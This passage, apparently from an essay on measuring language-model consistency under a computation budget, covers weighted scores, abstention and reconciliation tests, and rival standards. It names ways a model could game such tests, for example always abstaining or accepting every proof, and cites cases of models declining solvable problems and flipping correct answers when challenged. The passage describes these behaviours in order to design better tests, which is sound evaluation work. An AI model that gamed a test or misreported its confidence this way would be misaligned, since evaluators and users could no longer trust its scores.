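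$$S = \frac{w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + w_3e_3 + w_4e_4}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4}.$$

With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, model A scores $(4 + 4 + 2.3)/1.6$, or about 6.4%, and model B scores $(13 + 5 + 1.3)/1.6$, or about 12.1%. Lower is better, so A wins clearly. Other weights give other results:

| Weights for tiers 1 to 4 | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 6.4% | 12.1% | A |
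| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6.0% | 11.5% | A |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 10.2% | 12.7% | A |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 11.7% | 12.0% | A, barely |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 15.1% | 14.2% | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 19.5% | 14.3% | B |

We can work out exactly when the ranking changes. Subtracting A's excess from B's in each tier shows that A has the better score whenever

$$9w_1 + 2w_2 > 10w_3 + 22w_4.$$

If tier 4 has no weight and the weights never rise from one tier to the next, A scores at least as high as B, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each at least as large as $w_3$. If the first three weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, B scores higher once the weight of tier 4 exceeds 9/22, or about 0.41. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whether these models should be able to handle tier 4. Testers are supposed to use the budget to decide that, and when they publish a score they should include the tier 4 weight at which the ranking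 changes.

### The admission test

If tier 4 is above the budget and has no weight, a model can guess there without losing points. A flat penalty for contradictions would discourage guessing, but it would also punish the model for having limited computation. Two other tests check whether the model admits that it hasn't worked something out and whether it corrects itself when shown a proof, both of which it can do with limited computation.

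In the admission test, the tester mixes questions from above and below the budget and tells the model how the scoring works. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tells it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. The threshold follows from the penalty. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and a mistake costs $k$ points, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

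$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 3$ this gives 75%, and a coin-flip guess loses a point on average.

Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions within the budget and 100 above it. A model answers the first 100 correctly and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. It earns 150 points for its correct answers and loses 150 for its 50 wrong ones, so it scores 0. A model that declines every question also scores 0, while one that answers the first 100 correctly and declines the rest scores 100.

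A tester can check whether a model is declining questions it could have answered by using a method from *I-CALM* (2026), which asks a model that says "I don't know" for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. If the model declined 40 questions within the budget and 38 of its best guesses were right, it was too cautious.

Telling the model the scoring rule tests whether it can act on its uncertainty, but users will rarely state such a rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a mistake without telling the systems, to see how they behave by default. A tester could run both versions. A third version tests whether the model can recognise a hard question before using tokens on it. The prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tells the model not to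 start solving the problem and asks for its chance of success from 0 to 100. A system that does this well could send the hard questions to a solver.

Current evidence suggests that many models would do badly. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), models almost never declined problems that were beyond them, even when explicitly told they could. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. So a model's confidence may indicate fairly well which questions are harder for it, even if it poorly predicts how often the model will be right.

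A model's claim that a question is too hard doesn't prove that it is. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that o3 sometimes declined to write a proof on the grounds that the problem was too complex. It predicted that one problem could easily need several hundred lines, but Gemini 3.1 solved it in fewer than 50 steps. The tester should therefore use the published methods, not the model's judgment, to decide which questions exceed the budget.

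### The reconciliation test

The second test uses pairs that are above the budget and on which the model contradicted itself. In a new conversation, the tester gives the model both questions, both answers and a proof that the answers must match. The model has to check the proof, name the first faulty line if there is one, and then answer both questions again.

A model might change its answer because of the proof or because someone challenged it. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), simply telling a model "You are wrong!" cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 131 to 49. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 169 to 166. To separate the two causes, the tester needs several versions of the test:

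- a valid proof that the questions are equivalent
- a near-miss pair, with a proof that contains a false step
- a bare statement that the questions are equivalent, with no proof
- the same two questions again, with no comment

If a model reconciles 80% of its contradictions when it is given a valid proof and 50% when it is given only the statement, the proof adds 30 percentage points.

About half of the proofs in the test should contain an error. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check 300 proofs, only 53 had errors, so a model that called every proof correct could have scored 82%. The best model, Gemini 3.1, scored 96% overall. Claude Opus 4.5 found the error in 75% of the 53 faulty proofs, and GPT-5.2 found it in 64%. Rejecting a sound proof was the more common mistake, and DeepSeek V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs. A model that fails to reconcile its answers may therefore just be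 bad at checking proofs, and the tester can find out by asking it only whether the proof is correct.

Grading near-miss pairs as pass or fail would lose information. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false theorems and sorted the responses into four grades. The best responses disproved the statement and recovered the original theorem, and the worst invented a proof of the false one. A similar scale would suit this test. The best response finds the false step in the proof and gives a case where the two statements differ. The next best finds the step but gives no case, the third rejects the proof without saying where it fails, and the worst accepts it.

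The proof should be presented in neutral wording, with no hint of who wrote it or what the user wants, because either could affect whether the model accepts it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests whether a model is more likely to accept an argument when a user raises it to dispute the model's answer than when the argument and the answer are presented side by side. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that an argument can persuade a model more when it appears to be the model's own earlier reasoning. The test should also include some pairs that the model got right. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tend to change their answers when someone withdraws a piece of support, even if the answers remain justified. A flawed proof might have the same effect, and the tester can use these pairs to count how many good answers the model gives up without reason.

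The proof has to be short enough for the model to check within its budget. Half of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proofs had more than 71 steps, but length made little difference to the leading models' performance up to a few hundred steps. A proof from a SAT solver might be far longer. The tester could then look for a shorter proof or let the model run a proof checker. If neither is possible, the test doesn't apply to that pair.

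Both test results should be reported beside the curve as separate numbers. If they were included in the weighted score, a model could offset contradictions about the rain by expressing uncertainty about the rule books.

### Rival standards

Under a flat standard, which counts every violation equally, the two models tie at 14.9% of pairs violated. This standard avoids disputes about tiers because it doesn't need a measure of how much computation each pair takes, but its result depends on how many pairs the tester writes for each tier. If the tester had written 250 pairs for each tier and each model's failure rate within each tier had stayed the same, B would have scored better, violating 16.3% of pairs to A's 21.5%.

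Another option is to expect of a model whatever people can manage, but human difficulty is a poor measure of what a model had the means to do. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that a problem can be easy for one model and hard for another, depending on their training and the shortcuts they have learned, and the differences between models and people may be larger still. A human norm would also excuse a program for failing to compare two 200-page rule books, even though someone might have bought it for that job. The option has some appeal because people are most likely to notice, and be annoyed by, contradictions they would not have made themselves, but data on people are better suited to predicting which contradictions users will catch without help.

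Under the strongest rival standard, demonstrated competence, a model is at fault for contradicting itself only if it can prove the equivalence when asked. This standard handles well the elementary slips that Arkoudas and Batzoglou found in long proofs, because each model recognised its own sampled errors when it saw them in isolation. They turn the idea into a score that compares a model's proofs with its separate judgments of the steps. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, which they interpret as the probability that one of its proofs agrees with its judgments. But the formula includes a logarithm that exaggerates small rates of conflict. Of the 300 proofs, 58 had a recorded conflict, so about 81% had none. A tester who uses this approach should report the raw share.

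Holding a model only to the equivalences it has proved rewards incompetence. In Wang and colleagues' study, the checker accepted between 36% and 94% of the proofs that models wrote without feedback. Under this standard, the weakest model could ignore 64% of the pairs and the strongest only 6%. A model could also lower the standard by refusing to write proofs. The jump from 56.4% to 80% shows that what a model can prove also depends on how much help it gets.

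A tester can keep the useful part of this idea by counting additional faults when a model has demonstrated competence, but never excusing faults because it hasn't. If a model proves that the two rule books agree and then gives opposite answers for them in the same conversation, the contradiction is a fault even if the pair is in tier 5. If the model can't prove that contraposition is valid, its failures on contraposition still count as faults.

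When the tester has a complete answer key, measuring accuracy alone is a serious alternative to measuring consistency. Gu and Chen argue that accuracy isn't enough because GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency is much lower than its accuracy. But their accuracy figure covers only the base questions. Scoring all five versions of every question for accuracy would have exposed the same mistakes.

Measuring consistency as well as accuracy shows whether a model tends to get both versions of a question wrong or only one. Suppose two models each get 10% of their answers wrong on 1,000 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions. The first gets both answers wrong in 100 pairs and is never inconsistent, while the second gets one answer wrong in 200 pairs and is inconsistent on 20% of them. Users of either model face the same risk of a wrong answer, but rewording the question would often reveal the second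 model's errors. Where an answer key exists, accuracy over all versions should come first, and the curve can help explain the errors. Without a key, as with forecasts or two rule books that nobody has compared, the consistency test may be the only evidence available.

### Objections

Any boundary between excused and unexcused failures is partly arbitrary. Paleka and colleagues say they had to pick some value for their limit on arbitrage profit. Publishing the whole curve removes much of the problem, because readers who disagree with the budget can apply their own. The tester can also move the budget by one tier in each direction and report whether any conclusion changes. In the example, A stays ahead when the budget is lowered to tier 2, but B moves ahead when it is raised to include tier 4 and all four tiers count equally. The second result matters to a buyer who expects the model to compare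 rule books.

The computation a pair requires also depends on the method. Verma describes hardness as a property of a problem and a solver together. The standard doesn't depend on computation predicting which pairs models will fail. Sorting pairs by the fastest published method makes mistakes easy to correct, because anyone who finds a quicker method can move a pair to a lower tier. The tester then has to recalculate every model's score.

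A more worrying objection is that the excused failures may be the dangerous ones. A hospital, for example, might use a model to check that a new set of dosing rules permits the same doses as the old one. That comparison could easily be in tier 4, where model A's contradictions have no weight, but those contradictions could still harm patients. A decision about whether to use the model should therefore start from its raw error rate on that kind of question, including errors that limited computation explains. On that basis, neither A nor B is fit to check dosing rules on its own.

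### When to raise the budget

High stakes justify a higher budget if more computation would prevent harm. Suppose a solver run costs 10 cents and catches a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 questions. It is worth running if the average harmful mistake costs more than $100. Mistakes in a hospital would easily exceed that threshold, unlike mistakes about film trivia. When the solver is worth paying for, as in the hospital, the system's builder can't reasonably excuse a mistake the solver would have caught by saying the model ran out of tokens.

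The case is stronger when nobody will check the answer before acting on it. Language models increasingly rewrite computer programs, and a rewritten program may run for years before anyone notices that it behaves differently from the original. Wang and colleagues found that every model they tested judged at least 66% of their program pairs correctly in free-form reasoning. That is far too low for a program that controls a pump, so it is reasonable to require a checkable proof of equivalence.

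High stakes don't justify a budget that no available method could meet. If no solver can compare the two sets of dosing rules, penalising the model for failing would worsen its score without making patients safer. The hospital should instead require the model to answer "unknown", and then either simplify the rules or have people compare them case by case.

### Ways to game the score

Several simple strategies would improve a model's score without improving its reasoning.

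| Strategy | Measure it fools | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" to everything | violation rate on equivalent pairs | near-miss pairs and negated questions |
| Give the same wrong answer twice | violation rate | consistent accuracy |
| Always abstain | violation rate | consistent accuracy and the admission test |
| Forecast 50% for everything | equivalence and negation checks | a penalty for inaccuracy |
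| Memorise the published laws in their usual wording | tiers 1 and 2 | new wordings and unusual combinations of laws |
| Accept every proof | reconciliation with valid proofs | proofs with a false step |

Being uniformly wrong is the hardest of these to catch, because measuring consistent accuracy requires an answer key, and consistency tests are most useful where there isn't one. The best available remedy is to include some questions with known answers in every tier. If a model gives matching wrong answers on 15% of those, the tester can expect a similar rate on the rest, provided the questions are alike.

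Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to reduce its violations might learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate. They suggest sampling the checks at random, or having an opponent generate checks it expects the model to fail. For a cost-graded test, the methods, laws and budget have to be public, but the questions can stay secret until after the test. Failures that an opponent finds need a separate curve, because they show how badly a model can do but give little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

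### Revising the budget

A budget goes out of date when a model gains new tools. Once the school's assistant can call a SAT solver, every tier 4 pair that the solver settles within the time limit is within the assistant's budget. The model still has to notice that it needs the solver, translate the rules into a formula and report the result correctly. A failure on one of these pairs would now point to a mistake in one of those steps, none of which takes much computation.

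When new tools change the weights, the tester has to rerun the questions, because applying the new weights to old answers would penalize a model for not using a solver it didn't have. Each published score should therefore include the date of the budget and a list of the tools. To compare a new model with an old one, the tester can run the new model once with only the old tools, to see whether the model itself has improved, and once with everything it has, to see what users will get.

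Proof assistants such as Lean allow a larger budget, because a model can search for a proof and have every step checked. But the tester must specify what kind of proof counts. *SemantEq* (2026) asked a model for proofs linking pairs of formal statements that don't say the same thing. When the prompt asked only for a proof that the software would accept, the model proved both directions for about two in five of these pairs. The proofs were sound, but a test pair needs a closer link than mutual implication. After adding an audit that allowed only certain kinds of step, *SemantEq* accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and 330 of the 407 equivalent ones. Since the audit rejected 77 equivalent pairs, rejection doesn't show that a pair is non-equivalent. A tester who uses such an audit should treat rejected pairs as unproved and leave them out of the count of violations until someone finds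 an acceptable proof.
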